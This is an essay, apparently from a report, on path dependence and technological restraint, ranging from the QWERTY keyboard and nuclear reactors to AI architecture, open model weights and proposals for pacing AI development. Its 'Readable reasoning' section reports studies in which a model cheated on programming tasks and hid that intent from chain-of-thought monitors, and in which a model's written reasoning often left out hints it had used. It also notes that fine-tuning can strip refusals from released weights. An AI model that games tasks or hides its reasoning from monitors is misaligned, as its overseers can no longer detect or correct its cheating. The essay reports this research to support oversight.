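Subsidies work in much the same way. If a government pays each adopter of A one unit from the beginning, people who prefer B will switch once A is more than 10 ahead, and people who prefer A will switch only once B is more than 30 ahead. That raises A's chance of winning from 50% to 74%. When B is already 100 ahead, the same payment changes nobody's choice, since even those who prefer A would lose 8 units by choosing it. Arthur therefore recommends that a government with a clear favourite tilt the process early. But a group usually knows the least about a new technology when it has the most influence over it, and Arthur admits that it may be hard to know which technology deserves the help.

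The model leaves out some things that could make lock-in weaker or stronger. Its adopters cannot wait, and nobody owns either technology or has a reason to promote it. If returns stop increasing after a while, two technologies may coexist. But if people care about what others will choose in the future, their expectation that A will win can be enough to make it win.

### The typewriter dispute

The best-known supposed case of harmful lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces it to Christopher Sholes, who rearranged the keys of an early typewriter so that its metal arms would jam less often. The United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Rival designs soon avoided the jamming. One of them, the "Ideal" keyboard, had a home row of ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words.

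QWERTY nevertheless became the standard by the mid-1890s. David attributes this to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and was first taught on QWERTY machines. Employers bought machines that trained typists could use, which gave new typists a reason to learn QWERTY. Typists could not easily relearn their skill, so manufacturers, who could change their keyboards cheaply, switched to QWERTY.

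David also thought the industry had settled on the wrong keyboard. August Dvorak had patented an alternative in the 1930s, and David cited US Navy experiments in which the extra speed recovered the cost of retraining within ten days.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), which concludes that QWERTY is about as good as any alternative. They write in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) that they located a copy of the Navy study at a Vermont organisation that promoted Dvorak's keyboard, after several large libraries had failed to find one.

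The Navy retrained 14 typists on Dvorak's keyboard. After 83 hours their average speed had risen from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%. Another 18 typists, who practised on QWERTY, gained only 28%. But the Navy didn't explain in its report how it chose either group, and it measured their progress differently. It compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, but used averages of the first four and last four tests for the QWERTY group. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that averaging the first four tests by itself cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent on his keyboard, was serving in the Navy at the time and reportedly ran the experiment himself.

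In the mid-1950s, a US government agency commissioned a more careful test. Ten typists who switched to Dvorak's keyboard needed well over 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. They then continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, who improved faster.

This is good evidence that an employer in the 1950s should not have retrained its staff, but weaker evidence about what a beginner should have learned in 1890, when few people had typing habits to unlearn. Other studies find a small advantage for Dvorak's design. Puffert reports estimates of 2 to 6% from the research that Liebowitz and Margolis cite, and about 10% from the ergonomics expert Donald Norman.

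Liebowitz and Margolis also show that typists on other keyboards won speed contests in the 1880s, so one lucky victory does not explain QWERTY's success. But Puffert points out that they never answered David's argument about typing schools. They suggested that rival manufacturers could have trained typists themselves, without showing that any did so when QWERTY was becoming dominant. Kay used probability theory and electronic searches to test several stories about the keyboard in *Separating Myth from Probability* (2011), and agreed with David and Arthur that historical accidents are important.

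Accidents of history may well have helped QWERTY win, but little seems to have been lost as a result. This fits Arthur's model, in which a technology can win by chance without being worse.

### Reactors and cars

Choosing a worse nuclear reactor could cost far more than choosing a worse keyboard. Most power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the core and slow neutrons. In *Nuclear Power Reactors*, Cowan (1990) argues from the industry's history that light-water reactors dominate largely because the US Navy developed them for submarines. They had a long head start when a civilian market appeared, and rival designs arrived too late to catch up.

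Gas-cooled reactors at first seemed likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*. Puffert adds that governments hurried light-water reactors into civilian use during the Cold War to demonstrate peaceful uses of nuclear technology. Each new light-water reactor then gave engineers more experience with the design, which made it the sensible choice for the next one.

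Cowan considers light water inferior to other designs, but nobody developed those designs as much. With equal investment, a gas-cooled reactor might have turned out cheaper or run into expensive problems of its own. The history therefore helps explain why light water got ahead, but gives little evidence of how much was lost as a result.

Economists have more systematic evidence on cars. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) followed car-industry patents across 80 countries over several decades. They separated "dirty" patents for the internal combustion engine from "clean" patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles. Companies with a history of clean patents tended to produce more of them, as did companies whose inventors worked near others inventing clean technology. Dirty patents likewise encouraged further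 dirty ones.

This persistence might simply reflect lasting differences between companies, such as a founder's enthusiasm for batteries. But companies also shifted towards clean patents when fuel became more expensive for their customers. A large enough price change can therefore redirect research, though doing so becomes more expensive as knowledge about dirty technologies accumulates.

### How to tell harmful lock-in from a better product

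A dominant technology may have won because people liked it more. Sony's Betamax and JVC's VHS, which were incompatible video cassettes, competed in the 1970s and 1980s. VHS won partly because suppliers joined the side they expected to win, which is path dependence. But its cassettes also ran longer. Sony's early ones could not hold a full American football game, and many buyers cared more about playing time than about cassette size.

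In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis accept that early choices often have lasting effects and that people later regret some of those choices. But they count the result as a market failure only if somebody could have known of a better option and had a feasible way to reach it, at the time or later. Under this strict test, keeping an old technology is efficient if switching would cost more than it gains, and a bad outcome is bad luck if nobody could have known better.

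They expect few cases to pass, because a better option is a business opportunity. In Arthur's second example, everyone has the same tastes. Technology A is worth 10 units at first and gains 0.1 with each adopter, while B starts at 4 and gains 0.3. Each newcomer chooses A, although B would be worth more to everyone after the first 30 adoptions. But if a company owns B, it can pay the first 20 adopters a total of 63 units to choose it. After that, B is worth at least as much as an untried A, and the company can recover its money by charging later customers.

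Laboratory evidence also suggests that harmful lock-in is uncommon. Hossain and Morgan ran experimental markets in 2009 and found no case of people staying with an inferior product, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021). However, a laboratory cannot easily reproduce the decades of accumulated skills and equipment that made switching hard for typists and railways.

Britain's coal railways come closer to passing the test. They kept using small, antiquated wagons until the mid-twentieth century. Puffert describes work by the historian Peter Scott, who estimated that modern wagons would have cut railway operating costs by about 56% and earned society a return of about 24% a year. Another scholar, Van Vleck, had defended the small wagons as convenient for delivering small loads, but Scott found that few customers benefited from this.

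Collieries owned many of the wagons, and the law required the railways either to carry them or to compensate their owners. A railway would also have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone. Engineers knew how to build better wagons, but no single owner could profit by being the first to switch. The government nationalised the railways and collieries after the Second World War, and the old wagons were soon replaced. Even this case may not pass the test, since Scott did not estimate the cost of changing the law and the ownership earlier.

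A farmer who wants to control pests with predatory insects faces a local version of the problem. Pesticide drifting over from neighbouring fields kills the insects, so the method works only if the neighbours use it too. Somebody has to persuade every farm in the area to adopt it, and there is no product owner to promote it.

The business-opportunity argument is strongest when customers pay for what makes the alternative better. It is weaker when most of the benefit goes to other people, as with cleaner air or a lower risk of catastrophe. A company could then know which technology is better for society and still earn nothing by introducing it.

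### Chips, software and model architecture

AI has the kind of interdependence that David found in typewriters. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that research ideas often succeed or fail depending on whether they suit the available hardware and software. Suitable chips for neural networks, the basis of today's AI systems, took decades to arrive. Graphics processors, designed for video games, turned out to be very good at the required arithmetic. In 2012 researchers used 16,000 conventional processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team matched this with two such cores and four graphics processors.

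Chip designers have since optimised their products for the models that people already train. Programmers write software for those chips, and researchers favour models that run well on both. A new *architecture* (the basic design of a model's computations) must compete with one that others have supported for years, so it may look worse than it would with equal support.

A 2025 decision by the Chinese developer MiniMax shows how hard it is to separate the two explanations. In January, it released a large model that mostly used a form of *attention*, the step in which a model relates each part of a text to the others, that needs less computation than the standard form. In October, it returned to the standard form for its next generation, M2. The company said that the alternative had weakened complex reasoning at large scale and that the software for running it was less mature. The weaker reasoning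 suggests that the standard form is simply better, but the software gap exists because the standard form is more popular.

Other developers kept trying. In the same month, Moonshot reported in *Kimi Linear* (2025) that a mixture of the two forms had outperformed standard attention in its own comparisons, while using up to 75% less of the memory that a model needs to keep track of a long text. In 2026, the company credited a new architecture for the gains of its Kimi K3 model. Some developers can evidently still benefit from changing the architecture, so it is not completely locked in.

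That fits Liebowitz and Margolis's argument. A cheaper or more capable architecture saves its developer money, so some company will pay for the software it needs. Companies don't have that incentive to fund an architecture that is only easier to inspect, unless customers or regulators ask for it. A group that cares about inspection could pay for the missing software and chips itself. By Arthur's reasoning, its money would go furthest before the next generation of hardware is designed around another architecture.

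### Readable reasoning

Developers face a similar choice over how their models reason. Through 2025, commercial reasoning models wrote out their intermediate steps as text, called a *chain of thought*. Anyone with access to this text can look for signs that a model is cheating or planning something harmful.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, calls the ability to monitor models by reading their reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" and asks developers to consider how their training and design decisions affect it. Earlier that year, OpenAI's researchers had found that a weaker model could catch a stronger one cheating on programming tasks much more reliably when it read the stronger model's reasoning than when it saw only the actions. But when they trained the stronger model to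 avoid suspicious thoughts, it often kept cheating and left the intention out of its written reasoning.

Even without such training, the text can be incomplete. Anthropic's researchers slipped hints into test questions and found that when the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average. Abandoning readable text would therefore remove a useful but unreliable form of oversight.

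A model can also reason without words. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao and colleagues at Meta, 2024) describes one method. Normally, a model turns its internal state into a word, then reads that word back before taking the next step. With this method, it feeds the internal state directly into the next step. A choice among 100,000 possible words carries at most about 17 bits of information. An internal state of 8,000 numbers with 16 bits each can hold 128,000 bits, although a model may not use most of that capacity. In the paper's tests, the method did better than written reasoning on logic problems that required a search, but worse on school mathematics.

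If later versions become clearly more capable, a developer that prefers readable reasoning will be like the person who prefers B in Arthur's model. If it considers readability worth two units of performance, it will keep its readable models until its rivals' unreadable ones are more than two units better. Each rival that switches brings more engineers, software and perhaps specialised chips to the new method, which widens the gap. The developer may then abandon readable reasoning, even if it likes it as much as before, because it would otherwise be too far behind. It would also bear that disadvantage alone, while everyone would benefit from its catching a dangerous model.

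But readable reasoning is also useful to its developer. Engineers use it to find out why a model failed and to notice when it has learned to cheat in training. Models also learn to reason from a vast stock of human writing, and there is no equivalent stock of internal states to learn from. Readable reasoning can survive without any agreement if these advantages exceed the gain from dropping text, and a binding rule could be enough to preserve it if they fall somewhat short.

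Wordless reasoning remained mostly a research topic through 2025. Outsiders have difficulty following what has happened since, because American companies hide much of their models' reasoning to hinder distillation, and the public cannot check whether that reasoning is still readable.

If the industry did abandon readable reasoning and later regretted it, the cause would not be a lack of foresight, since researchers at the leading companies have already described the danger. Whether the result passed Liebowitz and Margolis's test would depend on whether the developers could feasibly have acted together to keep reasoning readable.

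### Steps that nobody can take back

Lock-in makes changing course expensive, but not always impossible. Spain's railways use a wider gauge (the distance between the rails) than France's, and Puffert gives an estimate of $5 billion for converting them. The price has deterred Spain so far, but Spain could still pay it. Likewise, a developer that regrets training a model to reason without words can go back to training one whose reasoning people can read, if it accepts the expense and months of delay.

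Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy the file, run it on their own computers and train it further. The developer can take down its own copy and change the licence, but it cannot delete the copies that others hold. Users can also remove a model's learned refusals with modest further training, and the developer cannot repair a failed safeguard in copies it doesn't control.

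Filtering a model's training data before release reduces the danger, but it doesn't make the release reversible. O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed texts about dangerous biology from their models' training data, and the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such texts. However, a model that lacks this knowledge can still use it if someone supplies a document containing it.

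An example with invented numbers shows why irreversible steps call for more patience. A developer thinks there is an 80% chance that its model is safe to release and a 20% chance that it is dangerous. Releasing a safe model would bring benefits worth 10, while releasing a dangerous one would do harm worth 30 if nobody can withdraw it. Releasing the weights now has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. If the developer waits a year and learns for certain whether the model is safe, it loses a fifth of the benefits but avoids the harm, so waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 8 = 6.4.

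If the developer instead offers the model as an online service, it can withdraw the model as soon as problems appear. Suppose the harm by then is only 3. Starting the service now is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 3 = 7.4, which is better than waiting. Trying something out is a good way to learn about it only when it can be withdrawn.

Waiting to release a model protects the world only if other developers also wait. Epoch AI estimates that the best models with published weights are only about four months behind the best closed ones. If a rival publishes an equivalent model a few weeks later, the danger is the same as if the first developer had released its own, and the rival gets the users and the credit.

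## When has restraint slowed or stopped a technology?

Rivals can undo one AI developer's restraint, but people have left other valuable technologies unused for decades, in some cases worldwide. How often similar restraint could last in AI depends on why societies adopt technologies.

### Does technology follow its own logic?

*Technological determinism* is the view that technology develops by a logic of its own and shapes societies more than they shape it. Scholars mostly use the term to criticise each other. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now works on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind, argued in 2015 that it covers a family of different claims, some of them quite sensible. He described several of them in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours:

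- *Technological politics*: people pursue political aims through what they build. Planners gave Paris straight boulevards partly so that cavalry could reach riots quickly.
- *Technological momentum*: past investment tends to lock a system in, as when a spread-out city built for cars is difficult to turn into one for pedestrians.
- *Unintended consequences*: nobody is really in charge, because each invention has effects that its makers did not foresee.
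- *Autonomous technology*: efficiency dictates what people build. The French thinker Jacques Ellul held that people do make choices, but under coercion.

Their opponents, the *social constructivists*, studied how particular inventions came about. They found people with competing visions who didn't know what the result would be, and concluded that even the bicycle could have turned out differently. Dafoe thinks both camps can be right, because individual decisions stand out when you study one workshop for a year, while trends appear over a thousand years. He compares this to the sea, where the wind explains the ripples but the Moon explains the tides.

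Dafoe attributes the long-run trends to competition. If one country adopts a technology that makes it richer or better armed, its neighbours can refuse it for a while, but eventually they either adopt it or lose resources to the country that did. He says technology only opens a door, and "it's military economic competition that forces us through". Competition can have this effect without a war, because governments can foresee a defeat and adopt the technology in time to avoid it, much as aircraft designers test wings in a wind tunnel instead of crashing planes.

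Societies have more choice when their rivals are weak or friendly, or when a technology gives its users little advantage. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, pointed out that Britain has nuclear weapons and peaceful neighbours, so fear of invasion hardly drives its housing policy. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined but thinks warnings about national security still prompt governments to act.

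A fair test of the theory needs separate evidence of how much advantage a technology offered, such as what other users gained from it. Without that evidence, a defender of the theory can argue circularly that if a society gave up a technology and survived, the technology must have offered little advantage.

### Japan's firearms

Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603. In his account, the government gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until they had forgotten how. This lasted about two centuries. In 1853 the American Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with armed steamships to demand trade, and said he would return with more ships. Within 15 years the shoguns had fallen, and a new government set out to modernise the country.

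Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) made the story of Japan abandoning guns famous, but historians of Japan have objected to much of it. Feudal lords kept arsenals and gunnery schools throughout the Tokugawa period, and the historian David Howell has described how farmers used guns against the boar and deer that ate their crops. Demand for guns fell largely because the civil wars had ended.

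If the historians are right, Japan did not give up a weapon it needed, but the case still fits Dafoe's mechanism. Nobody inside the country had much use for better guns and, as Wiblin noted, the sea made Japan hard to invade, so gunmakers had little reason to improve their designs. European states had more reason to improve theirs because they fought each other constantly. The resulting gap in weapons did Japan almost no harm for two hundred years, but it then left the country unable to refuse Perry's demands.

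### Research that moved elsewhere

In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research to cell lines that already existed. Embryonic stem cells can develop into any tissue of the body, but scientists usually destroy an embryo to obtain them. Private donors, state governments and other countries could still fund research on new lines. The restriction lasted until March 2009.

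*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) estimated how much American research the restriction prevented. It counted separately how often American and foreign authors cited 16 important early papers on human embryonic stem cells, and did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes. American scientists had pioneered both fields in 1998, but the restriction affected only stem cell research.

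By this measure, American work on embryonic stem cells fell 35 to 40% short of what Furman and colleagues would have expected. The shortfall was about 59% in 2002 and 2003, and 29% from 2004 to 2007. In 2007 alone, the gap was too small to distinguish from chance.

Scientists recovered by finding other money or other partners. The 25 leading American universities caught up almost completely after 2003, but other institutions recovered only partly. Harvard opened a stem cell institute in 2004, raised about $50 million for it from donors within two years, and kept the work physically separate from anything federally funded. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell behind only in 2001.

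Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, counted publications instead and found no significant effect on the American total. Scientists in the United States contributed to 34% of the world's papers on human embryonic stem cells up to 2010, the same share as in RNA interference and slightly more than in other stem cell research. This conflicts less with the other estimate than it seems to, because only 42 of the 1,847 papers published by 2010 appeared in the field's first five years, so even a deep slump in those years would barely change the total.

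Even the larger estimate implies a small effect worldwide. If the United States would otherwise have done a third of the world's work and did 40% less, total effort was about 13% lower. Under the square-root rule used earlier for AI research, that would have slowed progress by about 7%.

Others also did more to support embryonic stem cell research because the American federal government did less. American states provided $250 million for it in 2007 alone, and California became its centre. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in China, India and Brazil in which people called regenerative medicine a strategic field to enter because countries such as the United States were reluctant. Germany, Italy and eight other countries had tighter rules on the research itself, which evidently reduced it there: they produced 28% of papers on other stem cells but only 11% of those on embryonic ones. Countries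 with permissive rules produced 43% of papers on other stem cells and 54% of those on embryonic ones.

European restrictions on genetically modified (GM) crops had a similar result at first. The European Union approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004. Over that period, the area planted with GM crops worldwide nearly tripled, from about 28 to 81 million hectares, mostly in the Americas. The chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business from Germany to North Carolina in 2012. Since 2015, EU members have been able to ban cultivation without proving that a crop is dangerous, and more than half of them have done so. European farmers feed their animals imported soya, most of which is genetically modified.

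Europe's reluctance also changed what other countries grew. In 2004 Monsanto shelved a GM wheat, largely because North American farmers feared losing their customers in Europe and Japan. In 2020 Argentina became the first country to approve a GM wheat for commercial growing, but it allowed sales only on the condition that Brazil agreed to import it. A group that buys enough of a product can therefore restrain producers it does not govern. Europeans had this power over soya too, but did not use it because their own farmers wanted the cheap feed.

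### Restraint that spread

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in spray cans and refrigerators, damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The United States and a few other countries banned them from most spray cans in the late 1970s. World production fell for some years, but by the mid-1980s growth in other uses had largely offset the decline.

The Montreal Protocol, signed in 1987, had a far greater effect. With minor exceptions, industrial countries stopped making CFCs by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. Every country eventually joined.

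Members had to stop buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty, so staying out meant losing more trade as more countries joined. Suppose a country gains 3 by staying outside and making CFCs, but loses trade worth 5 times the fraction of the world economy inside the treaty. It does better outside until the members make up 60% of the world economy, and better inside after that. In the terms used earlier for races, the trade rules turned a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and the early members only had to get the treaty past the point where joining became the better choice.

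Poorer countries also got ten extra years and, from 1990, money to convert their factories. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

The treaty had two further advantages. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, could sell substitutes, so it had little to fear from a ban that applied equally to its competitors. Violations can also be detected by measuring the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again.

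### A ban that nobody could check

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, came into force in 1975. The convention does not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly built the largest programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical business. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A leading scientist in the programme defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

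Ken Alibek, one of its senior managers, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. American restraint could hardly have set an example for them, because they did not believe it existed.

Most countries that could have built biological weapons seem not to have done so. One reason was moral revulsion. Another was doubt about their usefulness, since germs act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the attacker's own side. The United States already had nuclear weapons, and its officials worried that a cheap alternative would mainly help poorer states. Dafoe's mechanism predicts restraint under these conditions. It does not explain why the Soviet Union worked on biological weapons for twenty years, unless its leaders overestimated their usefulness.

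### A ban with little to resist

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the resulting child can pass the change on. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Apart from a third child from the same experiment, no other such birth came to light over the next several years.

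About 75 countries prohibit starting a pregnancy with a genetically edited embryo, and the US Congress bars the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to try it. Clinics also need licences, and scientists need employers and journals, so a scientist who goes ahead anyway risks their career for an uncertain result.

The temptation to edit embryos has also been weak. Most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can already avoid it by choosing among unedited embryos. Mistakes in editing could harm the child, and a country seeking an advantage over its rivals would have to wait decades for the children to grow up. The ban will be harder to maintain if editing becomes safe and parents are willing to pay for it. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive raised about $30 million to study the method.

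### Technologies resisted despite their value

Katja Grace argued in her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people concerned about AI dismiss restraint too quickly, and she listed many technologies that societies have held back. AI Impacts, the research group she co-founded, has since examined some examples more closely in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. Its researchers looked for cases in which somebody passed up large expected gains from a technology because it would harm others. They found candidates by brainstorming, asking people and reading related work, and then chose promising ones to study.

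AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that the group has investigated and eleven that it has not, including CFCs, GM crops and the genetic engineering of humans. The list can show that restraint is possible and how it works, but not how often it succeeds, because it leaves out the technologies that people tried and failed to stop.

*What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) draws lessons from the three cases the project investigated. The one with the most money at stake is geoengineering, which could cool the planet by, for example, spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Its benefits might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, about a thousand times its cost. The proposal dates from 1974, but climate scientists treated the subject as taboo, which kept a promising line of research small for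 three decades without a treaty. A 2006 paper by Paul Crutzen, one of the most respected climate scientists, was enough to end the taboo, and the number of papers increased more than twentyfold within two years. Activists have still managed to stop even small outdoor experiments.

Countries have held back nuclear power through bans, as in Italy, or through expensive rules. Korzekwa estimates that safety oversight has made American plants ten times as expensive to build. Engineers had been learning to build plants more cheaply until about 1970, when costs began to rise. With fewer plants to build, they learned less, so limits on using a technology can also slow its development. If each doubling of the number of plants lowers the cost of the next one by 20%, an industry that stops at 100 plants instead of 800 misses three doublings, and its last plant costs almost twice as much as it would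 have after 800.

The remaining case is human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Korzekwa thinks they might have brought Covid-19 vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. The first Covid-19 challenge trial took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route. Ethics committees and regulators take the blame when they approve something that goes badly, but get little credit when it goes well and face no penalty for refusing a good proposal.

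As that example suggests, effective restraint can still be a mistake. Korzekwa is also unsure how strongly anyone was tempted to defy the norms, since most of the benefit of cleaner air or earlier vaccines goes to the public. If a technology is worth a trillion dollars to the world but only a few billion to any company that could build it, companies have much less incentive to build it than its total value suggests.

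### How far do the cases carry over to AI?

| Technology | Private gain from going ahead | Can outsiders detect it? | Who could do it | Military value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embryonic stem cells | Modest at first | Yes, from publications | Many laboratories | Little |
| GM crops | High for seed companies | Yes, by testing the crop | Several large companies | Little |
| CFCs | High, but with substitutes | Yes, by measuring the air | A few dozen producers | Little |
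| Biological weapons | None | Rarely | Many states | Doubtful |
| Heritable genome editing | Small so far | Rarely, unless somebody tells | Many clinics and laboratories | Little |
| Frontier AI | Very high | In part | A handful of companies | High |

The clearest reason to expect AI to be harder to restrain is that companies can profit from it. Korzekwa expects them to capture the value of AI more easily than that of nuclear power or geoengineering. When he wrote in 2023, AI attracted about $100 billion a year in funding. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta alone planned about $725 billion in capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. AI companies also have no harmless substitute to sell in place of their best models, whereas DuPont had one for CFCs.

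Military value supports the same conclusion. Dafoe's mechanism should be strongest for technologies with military value, and the Soviet programme suggests that one side's restraint may not reassure the other if neither can inspect the other's laboratories.

Visibility is less clearly a problem. Korzekwa points out that a nuclear plant is unmistakable from an early stage of construction, whereas a data centre that trains a dangerous model may look like one that updates a search engine. But training a frontier model takes a great many specialised chips, which come from a few manufacturers, so a secret AI programme would probably be harder to hide than one that needs only fermenters and freezers.

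AI has only a few leading developers, an advantage that stem cell policy never had, but this may not last. Dafoe argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours that once computing is cheap enough, any doctoral student can experiment and somebody is likely to make the breakthrough. If computing keeps getting cheaper, more developers will be able to build a given system each year, and an agreement among today's leaders will cover a smaller share of them.

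Norms may also come too late to stop AI research the way the taboo stopped geoengineering research, because thousands of people have already built careers on AI. Accidents can still change opinion in an established field. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and Germany decided to close its plants after the Fukushima disaster in 2011. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed incidents with its own agents. However, the reaction to an accident is hard to steer. Korzekwa thinks Chernobyl was a good argument for responsible reactor design, but much of the public took it as an argument against reactors altogether.

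Restrictions on use may slow the development of AI less than they slowed the development of nuclear power. Engineers had to build reactors to get better at building them, and somebody had to buy each one. An AI company can test a new model on its own staff's work and use it to help build the next one, though without customers the company would eventually run short of money.

The cases also differ in how much harm one holdout can do. Damage to the ozone layer depends on total emissions, so a country that keeps making 5% of the world's CFCs does roughly 5% of the original damage. The danger from nuclear plants also grows with their number. Korzekwa warns that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, in which case limits as strict as those on nuclear power would not be enough, because some countries kept building reactors under them.

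Even so, incomplete restraint could delay the frontier by roughly the time that the best holdout needs to catch up.

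## What would let societies set the pace of AI development together?

If a group slows only its own AI development, the overall pace slows only until a holdout catches up. To slow it for longer, the group has to bind others too. A government can bind every developer in its territory by law. Developers can bind one another with promises that take effect only if enough of them join. Whoever controls an input that all developers need, such as advanced chips, can slow everyone by rationing it.

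Such measures are usually called *pacing*. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI systems above a specified capability level. The group, which forecasts AI progress, published its proposals in August 2026. A week earlier, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing, a more modest request than an immediate slowdown.

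### What a law can reach

If every American developer has to wait, none of them falls behind another American developer by waiting. This addresses the argument Anthropic gave for dropping its pledge to pause, at least inside the United States.

The law has no direct effect outside the United States. AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, so a purely domestic law would gain about that much time. An international agreement could gain years, perhaps decades. The group still favours starting with a domestic law because China might follow, the experience would help in designing a treaty, and the United States could speed up again if China were about to take the lead.

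If an international agreement collapses, it could also lead to a faster race than the one it stopped. While the agreement lasts, countries accumulate chips that they are not allowed to use to develop more capable AI, and after a collapse they can start using all of those chips at once. AI Futures Project's plan for a treaty therefore includes a mutual threat to destroy computing hardware.

### Promises that depend on others

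A conditional promise protects a developer from pausing alone. Suppose four companies would each gain 2 if all of them paused, and a company that pauses while any other carries on loses 3. One company thinks each of the other three is 80% likely to join, independently, which makes the chance of all three joining 51%. Its options are worth:

- pause unconditionally: 0.51 × 2 − 0.49 × 3 = −0.45
- promise to pause only if all four do: 0.51 × 2 = 1.02

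Companies can safely make the conditional promise because it takes effect only if all of them agree. The most reluctant company can therefore block the agreement, unless the others go ahead without it and accept that it may overtake them.

A company may also sign an agreement to pause and then secretly break it. Suppose complying is worth 2 to the company, while cheating is worth 3 if the others keep pausing and nothing if they find out and return to racing. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below one in three, so inspectors who would catch a cheat half the time would be enough to deter it.

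In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for the capabilities of AI models to improve more slowly. Amodei wanted companies inspected by "embedded evaluators", outsiders with the same continuing access to a company as its employees. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and he wanted democratic governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones.

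Competition law makes agreements between companies difficult, because competitors who jointly delay their products look like a cartel, whatever their reasons. Amodei conceded that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he suggested that governments might host the discussions and grant limited antitrust exemptions for cooperation on safety. The exemptions would need to be narrowly worded, since a company could use the same meetings to protect its prices.

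### Who controls the chips

Under the square-root rule used earlier, a developer with 1% of the world's research effort slows progress by about 0.5% if it shuts down. A company that makes a machine every chip factory needs can slow progress much more. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips would otherwise double each year, from 100 to 200 and then 400. If the company halves the number of new chips by withholding machines, the stock reaches 150 after one year and 250 after two. If pace grows with the square root of computing power, it is then 13% lower than it would have been after the first year and 21% lower after the second.

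The company's power over the pace of AI development comes from buyers' lack of an alternative, not from its wealth, so the company can have that power with only a small share of the world's resources.

Those who control the chip supply could lose their power over the pace of AI development. A deep cut in chip sales gives buyers a strong reason to develop a substitute, and the chips they already own keep working. Better algorithms also let developers do more with the same hardware.

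Suppliers don't necessarily want a slower pace. Nvidia sells most of its chips to the companies racing to develop AI. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes its chief executive, Jensen Huang, as having opposed Amodei all year on China and openly available models.

So far the United States has mainly used its control of chips against China, which extends the American lead without slowing development at the frontier. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei wants the United States to go further by blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cutting off Chinese access to data centres elsewhere. He argues that a larger lead would give American companies room to develop their models more carefully. According to thezvi, he endorsed the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills for this purpose.

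American companies will use their lead to slow down only if a law or an agreement requires it. Otherwise each company still faces competition from the other American developers, who are at most a few months behind.

### Four options for a pacing law

AI Futures Project offers the American government four options: a temporary pause, minimum shares of computing power for certain uses, an age requirement for models that assist AI research, and a cap on assessed risk. It would begin with whatever is easiest to enforce and move towards rules that work better but need more preparation.

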